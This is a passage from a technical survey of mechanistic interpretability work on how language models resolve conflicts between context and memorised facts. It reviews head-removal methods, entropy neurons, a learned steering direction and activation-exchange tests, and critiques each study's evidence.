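The intervention removed nearly 2,000 context answers, but only 593 of them became memory answers. Dotsinski and colleagues report a memory rate of 94%, which leaves out the "neither" column, and they note the reduced total. The rate over all the questions is 64%. If the heads switched the model from the copied answer to the memorised one, strengthening them should have raised the support for the memorised answer as well as lowering the support for the copied one. These results fit a mechanism that only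 lowers $c$.

The result also depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the context answer and several that slightly favoured the memorised one. Turning off the first head, or multiplying the attention of the two strongest memory heads by five, raised the share of memorised answers from 15% to only 22%. Either the choice in this model depends on many heads, or the logit lens fails to identify the heads that most affect it.

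### Choosing heads by their effect and removing them

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) introduces PH3, a method that scores heads by path patching instead of by their direct contributions, then removes the highest-scoring ones. Removing memory heads should make the model answer from context more often, and removing context heads should make it answer from memory more often. The paper assumes that a head supports one source or the other.

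The researchers scored the heads on capitals only, and tested eight models on five datasets covering capitals, official languages, countries and continents. They counted answers that matched neither source in the denominator of both rates. They also compared path patching with a gradient-based way of scoring heads that takes less compute, and used a separate set of prompts to choose how many heads to remove. *CUB* (2025), a later benchmark that reruns PH3, retuned that number for each dataset and direction, which makes it harder to regard the removed heads as one fixed mechanism.

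Transfer from capitals to continents is an easy test, since a head like 15.7 that supplies general geographical information might pass it. Li and colleagues tested PH3 more widely, again with heads chosen on capitals. Their results are more mixed than their statement that the heads carry over only to closely related facts. In Llama 2 7B, removing context heads raised the share of memory answers after a single false sentence from 9.0% to 87.4% for athletes' sports, and from 1.1% to 74.0% for company headquarters. In Gemma 2B, the same method lowered the share of memory answers about book authors from 7.7% to 4.8%, and lowered accuracy on those authors from 73.0% to 33.3% when there was no conflict.

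Competition would explain why PH3 carried over in Llama 2 while scaling the memory head in Pythia did not. Copying works the same way for any subject, so weakening $c$ for capitals should also weaken it for headquarters. But recall depends on what a head's weights contain, so weakening $m$ for capitals may not affect other facts. This explanation is only plausible, because the two results come from different models and methods.

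### Heads that change sides

PH3 did much worse when a coherent passage supported the false answer. In Llama 2 7B, the share of headquarters questions answered from memory rose only to 12.1%, compared with 74.0% when a single sentence supported the false answer. Li and colleagues argue that the assumption behind PH3 is wrong, because the same head can support memory in one prompt and context in another.

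One experiment removed single attention heads from Gemma 2B and measured how the probability of each answer changed. After one false sentence, removing head 9.3 made the context answer 13 percentage points more probable, so the head had been suppressing that answer. After a coherent passage about the same kind of fact, removing it made the context answer 17 points less probable and the memory answer 9 points more probable. Head 13.5 showed the same reversal. Of the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context answer after one false sentence, two reversed and two did not.

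They report a similar reversal for whole layers, but the evidence for it is weaker. Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP made the memory answer less probable when there was no conflict, and more probable after a coherent passage. Simply damaging the model could produce this pattern. The model answered the prompts without a conflict correctly, so the probability of the memory answer could mostly only fall. After the passage, that probability started at 0.03 and had little room to fall further. The reversals of single heads are harder to explain this way, because other heads with a similar effect after one sentence still had an effect in the same direction after the passage.

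Surprisingly, removing more heads can help the memory answer less. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one helped the memory answer after a coherent passage. Removing the top-ranked head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them alone had helped.

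A model with just two attention heads shows how both results can arise without a switch. Li and colleagues built one by hand, with one head in each layer. At every position, the first head records the previous token. At the end of the prompt, the second head attends both to the word that followed the earlier "is" and to the country's name. For the former it writes the word itself, London, and for the latter it writes the country's capital, Paris. London wins if

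$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to London and to France, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes London and Paris.

Suppose the second head normally adds 4 to London and 1 to Paris, which makes it a context head. Removing the first head stops the second from finding London, so it attends only to France and adds, say, 3 to Paris. It has become a memory head, although its weights haven't changed. Removing either head lowers the logit difference, but removing both leaves no support for either city.

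Li and colleagues also show that training on both copying and recall can produce such a second head, though only in a simplified setting where the first head has already learned its task. This supports the idea that mixed heads can form, and the measurements in Gemma suggest that they do.

### Running the model twice

Their method, JuICE (for Just Run Twice), is designed to avoid this problem. It first scores each head on four examples, by how much strengthening or weakening the head changes the probability of the desired answer. A head qualifies only if its effect is never harmful in any form of conflict, and the method keeps the best 5 or 10, depending on the model's size. It then runs the prompt twice. The first run is normal and saves what the chosen heads write. In the second run, it adds a scaled copy of the saved output to each head's current output:

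$$\tilde{h}^{(2)} = h^{(2)} + \alpha\, h^{(1)}$$

In the two-head model with $\alpha = -1$, the first head's output becomes zero. The second head therefore adds 3 to Paris, and subtracting its saved output lowers London by 4 and Paris by 1. London ends at −4 and Paris at +2, so the model answers Paris. Removing both heads in a single run would have left the model with no answer. The saved output is useful because it records what the second head did before the intervention on the first head changed its input.

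Li and colleagues compared JuICE with PH3 and with a version of their own method that runs only once. The table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. They chose all the heads using facts about capitals.

| Method | Gemma 2B, no conflict | Gemma 2B, one false sentence | Gemma 2B, coherent passage | Llama 2 7B, no conflict | Llama 2 7B, one false sentence | Llama 2 7B, coherent passage |
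|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JuICE, one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

With JuICE, both models answered conflict prompts almost as accurately as prompts without a conflict. They must therefore still be able to recall the true answer after reading a passage that almost always makes them give the false one. Much of the gain comes from the second run, especially in Gemma. In Llama 2, PH3 did just as well as JuICE when the context was a single sentence, so JuICE's advantage in that model comes from the prompts with passages.

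This near-complete recovery fits both hypotheses equally well. If $c$ and $m$ compete, removing $c$ leaves the model with its memorised answer, and setting a switch to memory has the same result. Prompts about invented countries would be more informative, because the model has no memorised capital for them and $m$ is therefore zero. An intervention that weakens copying should make the model fail to repeat the stated capital, even though there is no conflict.

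JuICE can also steer a model towards the context, using different heads chosen on a task about changing the endings of proverbs. On NQ-Swap, where real passages contain a substituted name, it raised context answers from 24.5% to 49.5% in Llama 2 7B and from 18.5% to 35.3% in Llama 3 8B. Most of the gain in Llama 2 came from the second run, since the one-run version reached only 29.7%. PH3 did almost as well as JuICE on that model, at 48.2%. Even with JuICE, about half of Llama 2's answers and nearly two thirds of Llama 3's did not match the passage. The heads that work for short, regular sentences therefore seem to account for only part of what happens when a model reads a document.

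### Entropy neurons in the last layer

Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP adds its own output vector to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. Most researchers looking for where a model chooses between memorised answers and context have studied attention heads, but *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested a small group of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons. These neurons change how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary, with little effect on which token ranks highest. Earlier work had found that induction heads influence them, which suggested that they might restrain copying.

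The researchers identified these neurons by two properties of the output vector $w$. It should favour no token much more than any other, so its similarity to the stored token vectors $u_t$ should hardly vary:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t \cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

The vector $w$ should also lie mostly along directions $V_0$ that barely affect the logits, which makes $\rho = \lVert V_0^{\top} w\rVert / \lVert w\rVert$ close to 1. The 12 neurons selected in Phi-1.5 had the most extreme combination of low variance and high $\rho$, and made up less than 0.2% of the layer's neurons.

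They then fixed each neuron at its average activation and counted how many answers changed source. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of 12 other neurons. Fixing the entropy neurons changed more answers than fixing about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2. The figure was only 91% in Mistral-7B and about 92% in Pythia-1.4B, so the result in those two models could easily be chance. The random sets also match the entropy neurons only in number. In GPT-2 the entropy neurons have unusually large output vectors, so fixing them may be a larger intervention than fixing 12 typical neurons.

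The changes are small, and most of them don't involve memory. In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither source became context answers, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Only 0.4% of memory answers became context answers, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the neurons restrain copying in favour of memory. The change in answers that had matched neither source supports the claim about copying, but the small change in memory answers gives little support to the claim about memory.

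An ideal entropy neuron couldn't switch the model's answer, because it multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor $k$, which turns $\Delta$ into $k\Delta$. London's lead over Paris grows or shrinks, but its sign stays the same. Any change of answer has to come from real neurons' departures from this ideal. The researchers note that they studied one type of neuron in one layer, and only on prompts that repeat a sentence. They also can't explain why these neurons affect copying.

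### Context that weakens recall

Monea and colleagues compared the whole computation behind context answers with that behind other answers, without choosing components in advance. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject's name with special tokens that carry no text, restored groups of activations from the intact run, and measured how far the original answer recovered. Unlike recall from memory, context answers depended on processing spread across the network, but a few MLPs behaved very differently in the two cases. From these measurements alone, they could tell with 92.8% accuracy whether an answer came from the context.

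The researchers had expected the model to work in two distinct modes, as it would if it switched between recall and copying. Competition between the two would also produce a difference, because recall starts from the subject and copying starts from the false answer. Hiding the subject's name also disrupts recall more directly than copying, which may be one reason the context answers seemed so spread out. Still, the result suggests that context might alter recall in the MLPs.

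*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* tests this at the tokens of the subject, in models that accept both text and images. Each prompt makes a false statement in text, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asks about the same subject, either by naming it or by showing a picture of it. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country for 2.2% of buildings when the prompt named them and 83.0% when it showed them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the memorised artist for 4.0% of named artworks and 52.2% of pictured ones. But the difference varies greatly between models and facts. It was near zero for most birth years, and in Gemma-3-27B it was small throughout and sometimes reversed.

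The researchers studied the mechanism in three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first removed the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. For pictured subjects, removing these outputs in early or early-to-middle layers shifted the answer strongly towards the context. The effect was much smaller for named subjects, even though the same MLPs matter for recall in both cases when nothing contradicts the fact. Either these MLPs normally contribute less to recall from a name, or the false statement in the context had already weakened their contribution.

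To decide between these explanations, they stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For named subjects, this moved the model's preference sharply towards the memorised answer. When they also held the MLP outputs at those tokens to their values from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. The false statement therefore reaches the subject's vector through attention and changes what the MLPs there produce. For pictured subjects, blocking attention had only a small effect.

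The paper calls this the suppression of recall, but its measure, the log-probability of the memory answer minus that of the context answer, doesn't quite establish that. The difference would fall if the MLPs contributed less to "France", or if they contributed more to "Japan" because the vector now includes information from "Tokyo". Reporting the two probabilities separately would show whether context reduces $m$, adds to $c$, or does both.

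The researchers propose that names and pictures differ because a picture must pass through many layers before its vectors resemble those of the corresponding name. By then, it is past the layers in which the false statement could weaken recall. To test this, they took the picture's vectors from a later layer of a run without the false statement and inserted them at the first layer, which gave the model more layers to process them. The rate of memory answers fell towards the rate for named subjects, and came close to it when the vectors came from the last layers. Vectors from a late layer are unusual input for the first one, so some of the fall could reflect damage to recall.

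A second test avoids that objection because it changes only the prompt. When the researchers replaced the building's name in the false statement with its picture, models gave more memory answers to questions that named the building and fewer to questions that showed the identical picture. A different picture of the same building had a weaker effect. The choice of answer seems to depend on whether the subjects of the question and the false statement match early and closely enough for attention to connect them.

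This early effect of context is compatible with the late separation of the two answers' scores that Ortu and colleagues found, because the logit lens at the end of the prompt can't show that recall has already weakened at the subject's position. The false statement's effect on recall is also limited. In "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", the first "France" comes before "London" and can't attend to it, so its vector is the same as in a true sentence. A head at the end of the prompt could still extract Paris from that vector. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* suggests a similar explanation for why also blocking attention in the later layers slightly reduced the preference for memory.

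### Where plain competition falls short

In its simplest form, competition treats $c$ and $m$ as independent. If context weakens recall, a better formula is

$$\Delta = c - (1-g)\,m,$$

where $g$ is between 0 and 1 and grows when the prompt contradicts what the model recalls about this subject. With $g$ near 1, the model would answer from context even when its memory is strong, much as it would with a switch. But $g$ acts on recall about one subject, whereas $s$ in the switch formula also controls copying and carries no information about the fact.

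A prompt could say that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. This would test whether the false sentence affects only the answer about France or sets a general preference for context. If it affects only France, the support for Warsaw should be the same as without the false sentence. If it sets a general preference, the support for Warsaw should fall, even if the model still answers Warsaw because no other answer competes with it.

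A switch could also explain the heads that favour memory in some prompts and context in others, as head 9.3 does in Gemma. A variable in an earlier layer would encode which source to use, and these later heads would read it. Li and colleagues' two forms of context support the same false answer but differ in length, wording and coherence, so any of these differences could cause the reversal. To attribute the reversal to a switch, a researcher would have to keep the context and question the same and change only which source the model is supposed to follow.

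## Finding a single direction that switches the source

Minder and colleagues search for the direction using the same instructed pairs they use to measure pair accuracy. The prompts in each pair differ only in the instruction about which source to follow, which they call the intent. One prompt includes "Only consider the context in answering the query", and the other includes an instruction to ignore the context. Another version of the task replaces these instructions with "Context weight: 1" or "Context weight: 0".

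Patching between these prompts requires a model that follows both instructions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples built from Fakepedia, changing only its attention weights. This brought pair accuracy to 90–95%, depending on the evaluation, while ten worked examples in the prompt gave about 88% without any training. A model trained on instructions given as numerical weights also followed the verbal instructions well. The learned behaviour therefore wasn't tied to particular words, though training on the verbal instructions transferred less well to the numerical ones.

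Some of the passages reveal the memory answer. For a question about Pasi Rautiainen's citizenship, the passage makes him an honorary citizen of Tunisia but also calls him "Finnish-born". A model told to ignore the passage could still get the answer "Finland" from it.

### Which layers take in the instruction

The researchers patched only the attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. They used four kinds of pairs:

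| What the patch should transfer | Source run | Target run | Answer if the patch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intent to use memory | "Ignore the context" (Paris) | "Only listen to the context" (London) | Paris |
| The intent to use context | "Only listen to the context" (London) | "Ignore the context" (Paris) | London |
| The memory answer | Ignore the context, capital of France (Paris) | Ignore the context, capital of Italy (Rome) | Paris |
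| The context answer | Follow the context, which names London | Follow the context, which names Rome | London |

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are over four billion possible sets of layers to patch. Minder and colleagues use a search whose number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of layers. To follow an answer through the network, they use a method called the token identity patchscope, in which the model itself converts the vector at a layer into probabilities for tokens. The search has three steps:

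1. Patch from the first layer upwards, adding one layer at a time, until the source run's answer reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer, which need not be the last.
2. Drop layers from the start of this range for as long as the probability stays that high. The layers left are the base range.
3. If the answer later loses probability, also patch the layers where it changes by more than 0.05, until its final probability exceeds that of the target run's answer by 0.3.

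Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model's answer from the memorised one to the one in the context, or the reverse. These layers could have carried either the answer itself or just the intent to use one source, with later layers fetching the answer. When the patch pushed the model towards the context, the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 probably carried the intent.

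Patching only layers from 24 onwards was enough to transfer the context answer. Transferring the memory answer required patching layers 13 to 18 as well as layer 24. When layer 24 was left out, the patched memory answer became probable in layers 17 to 23, but its probability then fell again. Neither answer could be transferred effectively without layer 24, so the researchers suggest that this layer reads the intent and loads the matching answer.

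That order is clearer for the context answer than for the memory answer, whose layers overlap with those for the intent. The overlap may arise because the source and target questions in each pair name different countries, so some of these layers may transfer "France" rather than "Paris". Patching only layers 15 and 16 failed to transfer the memory answer, which suggests that the model finishes loading it after layer 16. It is hard to draw firm conclusions from the exact layers, however, because Minder and colleagues show that several different sets of layers can produce the same change.

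They also tested whether MLPs at the last token supply the memory answer. Patching all of them raised the average probability of the source run's answer to at most 54%, in layer 27. Patching attention in just seven layers raised it to 86% in that layer. They conclude that these MLPs play a limited direct part, though 54% is not negligible.

### Deriving the one-dimensional patch

Layer 16 is the last in the base range for the intent, so Minder and colleagues looked there for a single direction that carries it. Let $h$ be the residual stream after layer 16 at the last token, which has 4,096 coordinates in this model. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the same space (here a learned direction, not a token's stored vector). The matrix

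$$P = uu^{\top}$$

projects any vector onto the line along $u$, because $Ph = u(u^{\top}h)$ is just $u$ multiplied by the number $u \cdot h$. Any activation can then be split into two parts at right angles:

$$h = (I-P)h + Ph$$

The hypothesis is that $Ph$ holds the intent and $(I-P)h$ holds everything else. To test it, keep everything else from the target run and insert the intent from the source run:

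$$\tilde{h} = (I-P)h_{\text{target}} + Ph_{\text{source}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(u \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\big)\,u$$

This is the interchange along a direction described earlier. What is new is how the researchers find the direction. They freeze the model and adjust only $u$, so as to make the source run's answer $a_{\text{source}}$ as probable as possible after the patch. Over $N$ pairs, they minimise

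$$J(u) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \tilde{p}\,(a_{\text{source},n} \mid \text{target}_n;\, u)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the patched model's probability. The pairs run in both directions, so the same $u$ has to turn London into Paris and Paris into London. They train only on pairs that the model already answers correctly under both instructions.

A two-dimensional example shows what the patch does. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a target activation of $(-2, -6)$ and a source activation of $(10, 0)$. Their values along $u$ are −6 and +6. The patch adds $12u$ to the target and produces $(5.2, 3.6)$, whose value along $u$ is +6. Along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, the target keeps its value of 2 instead of taking the source's value of 8. If the intent lies along $u$, the patch transfers it without transferring whatever the perpendicular direction encodes.

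The method adapts distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, here "if the intent is context, give the context answer, otherwise give the memory answer", and searches for the part of the network's activations that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. The usual score for such a match, described in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), measures how closely the network's outputs after a patch agree with the algorithm's outputs after the corresponding change.

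### Replacing the instruction with a number

If the direction controls the source, the model shouldn't need an instruction or a source run. Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ to a constant $z$:

$$\tilde{h} = (I-P)h + z\,u$$

They chose $z = +6$ for context and $z = -6$ for memory based on performance on separate validation prompts. Unlike adding a fixed vector, setting $z$ gives every prompt the same value along $u$, whatever value it had before.

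The fine-tuned model reached 83% pair accuracy this way, compared with 95% when it had instructions and no steering. So on at least 83% of the test items, setting one number in one layer was enough to produce either answer. The steered prompts still asked the model to answer "considering the provided context", so steering towards memory had to override that request.

Steering with the same $u$, without retraining, gave 73% in the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, well above that model's result with instructions. Steering the base model, which has had no instruction training, gave 0% without examples. This is weak evidence against the direction because the prompts used a chat format and required one-word answers, and a model that can't answer in that form will fail whatever its value along $u$. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering the base model beat both its own result with instructions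 and the 83% of the steered fine-tuned model.

Steering also worked on two other kinds of question. One requires an extra reasoning step, such as inferring Tunis's country from the claims that London is in France and that Tunis is in the same country as London. The other is arithmetic with altered premises, such as $(5+1)/2$ when the context states that 5 = 9. Across these questions, steering worked nearly as well as instructions or better in the fine-tuned model, the original instruct model and the base model with examples.

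Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B and found a usable direction in each. Again, a direction learned in the fine-tuned model worked in the original instruct model and the base model of the same family. Each family needed its own direction and settings. The settings were −5 for context and +5 for memory in Mistral, and +150 for context and −100 for memory in Gemma. The sign has no meaning, since $u$ and $-u$ define the same line and nothing in the training makes zero the neutral point.

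They then returned to prompts with instructions and, without steering, measured how far apart the two intents lay along $u$. Across versions of Llama-3.1-8B (base or instruct, with training, examples or neither), the gap between the two intents' average values correlated at 0.908 with pair accuracy. The correlations for Gemma and Mistral were above 0.87. Minder and colleagues propose that the subspace is fundamental to the model, and that the model learns to set its value through each of the different ways of learning the task.

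### How much the word "fundamental" claims

The training procedure optimises $u$ to flip answers, so its success is limited evidence that the model normally uses $u$. For the exchange to work, the values along $u$ must differ between the two instructions, and later layers must respond when those values change. An optimiser could meet both conditions by exploiting a dormant pathway. Minder and colleagues could also switch the intent by patching the whole residual stream at layer 16, so the site does carry the instruction's effect in ordinary runs, though not necessarily along $u$.

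Many other directions might have worked too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for small changes, two steering vectors have the same effect on the output if they differ only in directions that don't affect it. If the output responded to 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, a vector could vary freely in the other 3,096. Fewer directions fit when $u$ must also separate the two intents, but more than one may still fit. Finding one direction that works therefore doesn't show that the model uses only that direction.

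The number of dimensions is also partly an assumption. Minder and colleagues chose one because the intent has two values. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies statements that hold only in a belief, a hypothetical or another time. A learned eight-dimensional subspace transferred from hypotheticals to the other types of prompt, but a single hand-built axis was specific to one type. In conflict prompts about colours, Shih and colleagues found that adding a second dimension roughly doubled the effect of an exchange, although dimensions derived from shuffled labels did at least as well.

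A random direction would be a poor control for $u$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it captures on average only 1/4,096 of the squared difference between two activations, so exchanging it barely changes them. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), which examines how models attribute their own answers, uses a stricter control. It removes the chosen direction, then finds the fewest other dimensions that together account for at least as much of the difference between the runs. The median size of these control subspaces ranged from 3 to 72 dimensions in OLMo-3-7B and from 6 to 186 in Qwen3-8B. Exchanging them changed the model's report in 0% and 2.6% of cases, respectively. A similar result for the layer-16 direction would show that not every equally large change flips the answer.

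Even a direction that passed this test might not represent the source choice. In the paper that introduced distributed alignment search, the researchers found a representation that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but it could be broken down into parts that represented the words' identities. Here the training pairs differ only in the instruction, so $u$ could represent having been told to ignore something, whatever the task. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the subspace affects instruction-following more generally. They could test this with instructions that don't involve memory, such as to ignore one of two paragraphs in the prompt. If $u$ also controlled which paragraph the model used, it would be more general than a switch between memory and context.

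Control was generally better when the model could copy its answer directly from the context. For $(5+1)/2$, a context stating that the whole expression equals 7 was easier to follow than one stating that $5+1 = 8$, which requires the model to calculate 4. This pattern would also arise if $u$ controlled only the strength of copying, since a pair could count as correct even if $m$, the support for the memory answer, never changed. The wrong answers in the arithmetic task could help to show whether $u$ controls only copying, because a model that answers 8 has copied from the context without using the copied value to finish the calculation.

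The 0.908 correlation is across versions of a model, not across prompts. In a version that has learned to follow the instructions, they should change the activations more along many directions, including ones that don't affect the answer, so a wider gap along $u$ is unsurprising. The versions also share most of their weights, so they aren't independent cases. A sharper test would use one version and check whether the prompts where it fails to follow the instruction are the ones with the wrong value along $u$.

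The best reply to these objections is that the direction works in models that were never fine-tuned on the task. If the optimiser had only found a mechanism that fine-tuning created, steering wouldn't have reached 73% in the original instruct model, which lacks that mechanism. The later layers of that model must already have been able to respond to $u$. Steering also worked in the base model with ten examples, which had no instruction training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) transferred directions between models and found that transfer worked best when the receiving model already showed some of the ability, which fits the idea that steering activates something already in the model.

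Steering was relatively ineffective in a base model fine-tuned on the task, which counts against the broader claim that every way of learning the task teaches the model to set this subspace. Minder and colleagues suspect that this is because the fine-tuned model's weights have moved furthest from those of the model in which they learned $u$. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that how well the direction transfers depends on how similar the two models' weights are, and the successful transfers were to close relatives of the model in which $u$ was learned.

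Transfer also doesn't show whether a model uses $u$ when it is neither steered nor given an instruction. Steering results in general have this gap, and Shih and colleagues designed their exchange of naturally occurring values to address it.

### Rotating the representation

The learned patch doesn't show what happens to the memory answer when the model follows the context. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) propose that context turns the final activation away from the memory answer without weakening the memory signal. They tested Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on 300 questions from two general-knowledge benchmarks, adding false contexts to the questions. They analysed only questions that a model answered correctly without the false context and incorrectly with it.

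Their argument depends on the rescaling step before the output, which divides the final activation by its length. Let $x$ be that activation without the false context, $x' = x + \delta$ the activation with it, and $w$ the stored vector of the correct answer. Its score changes from $S = w \cdot x / \lVert x \rVert$ to

$$S' = \gamma S + \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert x' \rVert}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert x' \rVert}$$

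The score can fall because the activation has grown longer, which makes $\gamma$ less than 1 and dilutes the signal, or because $\delta$ points partly away from $w$. Zhang and Lin found that $\gamma$ averaged 0.978 in Llama, about 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in GLM. Even in Llama, dilution would lower a score of 20 only to about 19.6, so they are right that it can't explain the large drops they observed.

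They then measured the cosine between $\delta$ and $w$, which would be −1 if the context only subtracted the correct answer's direction. The averages were −0.060 in Llama, −0.115 in Qwen and −0.146 in GLM. Because these are close to 0, Zhang and Lin conclude that the context moves the activation in a direction nearly perpendicular to $w$, leaving the memorised answer intact but bypassed.

The cosines don't support that conclusion. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\delta$ is at right angles to $w$, the equation gives $S' = S$, so the correct answer's score doesn't change. With lengths this stable, nearly all of the loss has to come from the small part of $\delta$ that points against $w$. That part can have a large effect because $\delta$ may be long. For example, if $w$ has length 100, the correct answer's score is 20, and $\delta$ is as long as $x'$, a cosine of −0.115 lowers the score by 11.5.

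A small cosine is even compatible with complete removal of the memory signal. Let the false context remove one unit along Paris's direction, add one unit along London's, and cause 12 units of unrelated change, all at right angles to each other. The cosine with Paris's direction is

$$\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 12^2}} \approx -0.08$$

which is within the range of the reported averages. Some unrelated change is unavoidable, because one prompt contains a false context and the other doesn't.

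Zhang and Lin also report that the cosine explains 90% of the variation in the score's drop in Qwen and 87% in GLM. The equation largely guarantees this when the lengths vary little, so the result reveals almost nothing about the mechanism. They did not intervene on the model, and they kept only cases where it followed the context, so they had no comparison with cases where it didn't. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) addresses those other cases, in which the model answers from memory despite a retrieved document.

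Other work does support the general idea that context can change an activation's direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) measured how context alters the vectors that represent whether a statement is true. Larger models separated relevant from irrelevant context mainly by a change in the vectors' direction, and smaller models by a change in the vectors' size. Context that contradicted the model's knowledge changed the vectors more than context that agreed with it.

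The steering experiments give better evidence that the memory answer remains available. Setting one value at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to −6 often brought that answer back, even with the false passage still in the prompt. The layers after 16 must therefore have been able to produce it, either from what the model had already computed or from their own weights. The memory answer could still have been absent from the final activation when the model answered from context.

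## Testing whether the unedited model uses that direction

Minder and colleagues could make Llama-3.1-8B give either the memory answer or the context answer by setting one number at layer 16. How much the model relies on that number for an ordinary prompt depends on both how strongly later layers respond to it and how much it varies without intervention. Suppose the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit along some direction, and that prompts the model answers from context lie 0.2 units higher on average than prompts it answers from memory. Adding 12 units would raise the logit difference by 6, enough to change almost any answer, but the natural difference between the two groups of prompts contributes only 0.1. Editing along this direction would therefore control the answer very well, even though the direction plays almost no part in how the unedited model chooses.

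Shih and colleagues tested whether the model relies on a direction by exchanging values that the model had produced by itself. They used directions built from differences in how much authority a prompt gives to a false claim, not the layer-16 direction that Minder and colleagues found, so their results can't show whether the model uses that direction.

### Steering beyond the natural range

Real steering vectors can be far larger than any change the model makes by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this for function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. Each test prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, and a matched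 prompt contained the same examples with the correct answers.

At the steered layer, the final-position activations of the two prompts differed by a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.80 and 20.22. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activation at the steered layer and every later one. When the researchers shrank the vectors to match the median differences, the effect fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

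Copying in the whole activation from the correct prompt, only at the steered layer, also had almost no effect (1.4% in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama). The correct examples must therefore influence the answer mainly through other layers or positions, so an edit of natural size at this site is unlikely to do much. The researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, and neither task involves a knowledge conflict. Their ratios may not hold for the choice between memorised answers and context, but the comparison is easy to run for any steering vector.

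Exchanging natural values avoids the problem of size, but the result can still mislead if the researcher trained the direction to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of exchanging two perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of exchanging the whole. So if exchanging the whole activation raises the logit difference by 2 and exchanging one direction raises it by 5, exchanging the rest must lower it by 3. The direction may have a larger effect only because it leaves out whatever lowers the logit difference, not because it isolates the variable more cleanly. The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described can produce this kind of effect.

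Distributed alignment search, the method that Minder and colleagues adapted, usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a published benchmark, its scores are typically two to three times those of patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. A direction calculated as the difference between two averages is not optimised for a larger effect. Under some simplifying assumptions, patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole activation. Shih and colleagues used directions of this kind, so their results are less vulnerable to this objection.

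### Exchanging authority between matched prompts

The main test uses pairs of prompts about the colours of familiar things. For example, grass is "definitely" purple in one prompt and purple according to an unverified rumour in the other. The model has to name the colour in both cases, and whichever of twelve colours scores highest counts as its answer.

Shih and colleagues estimated the directions from prompts whose context agrees with the model's memory. For example, a high-authority prompt states definitely that the grass is green, and a low-authority prompt reports it as a rumour. Context and memory both support "green" in these prompts, so the difference between the activations can't simply encode which source determined the answer. At each layer, the researchers averaged the final-position activations of 200 prompts of each kind and subtracted the low-authority average from the high-authority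 one.

They then took 400 pairs of conflict prompts, each with one low-authority and one high-authority prompt, and swapped the two prompts' values along the direction. They made the swap at eight layers in the same run (every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and from 12 to 26 in OLMo-2-7B), always using values saved from the partner's unedited run. Swapping at a single layer had a smaller effect, probably because later attention heads could still read the original wording in the prompt.

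Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the shares of high- and low-authority prompts on which the unedited model gives the context answer. Let $p_{L\leftarrow H}$ be the share for low-authority prompts that have received high-authority values, and $p_{H\leftarrow L}$ the share for the reverse. The researchers define

$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

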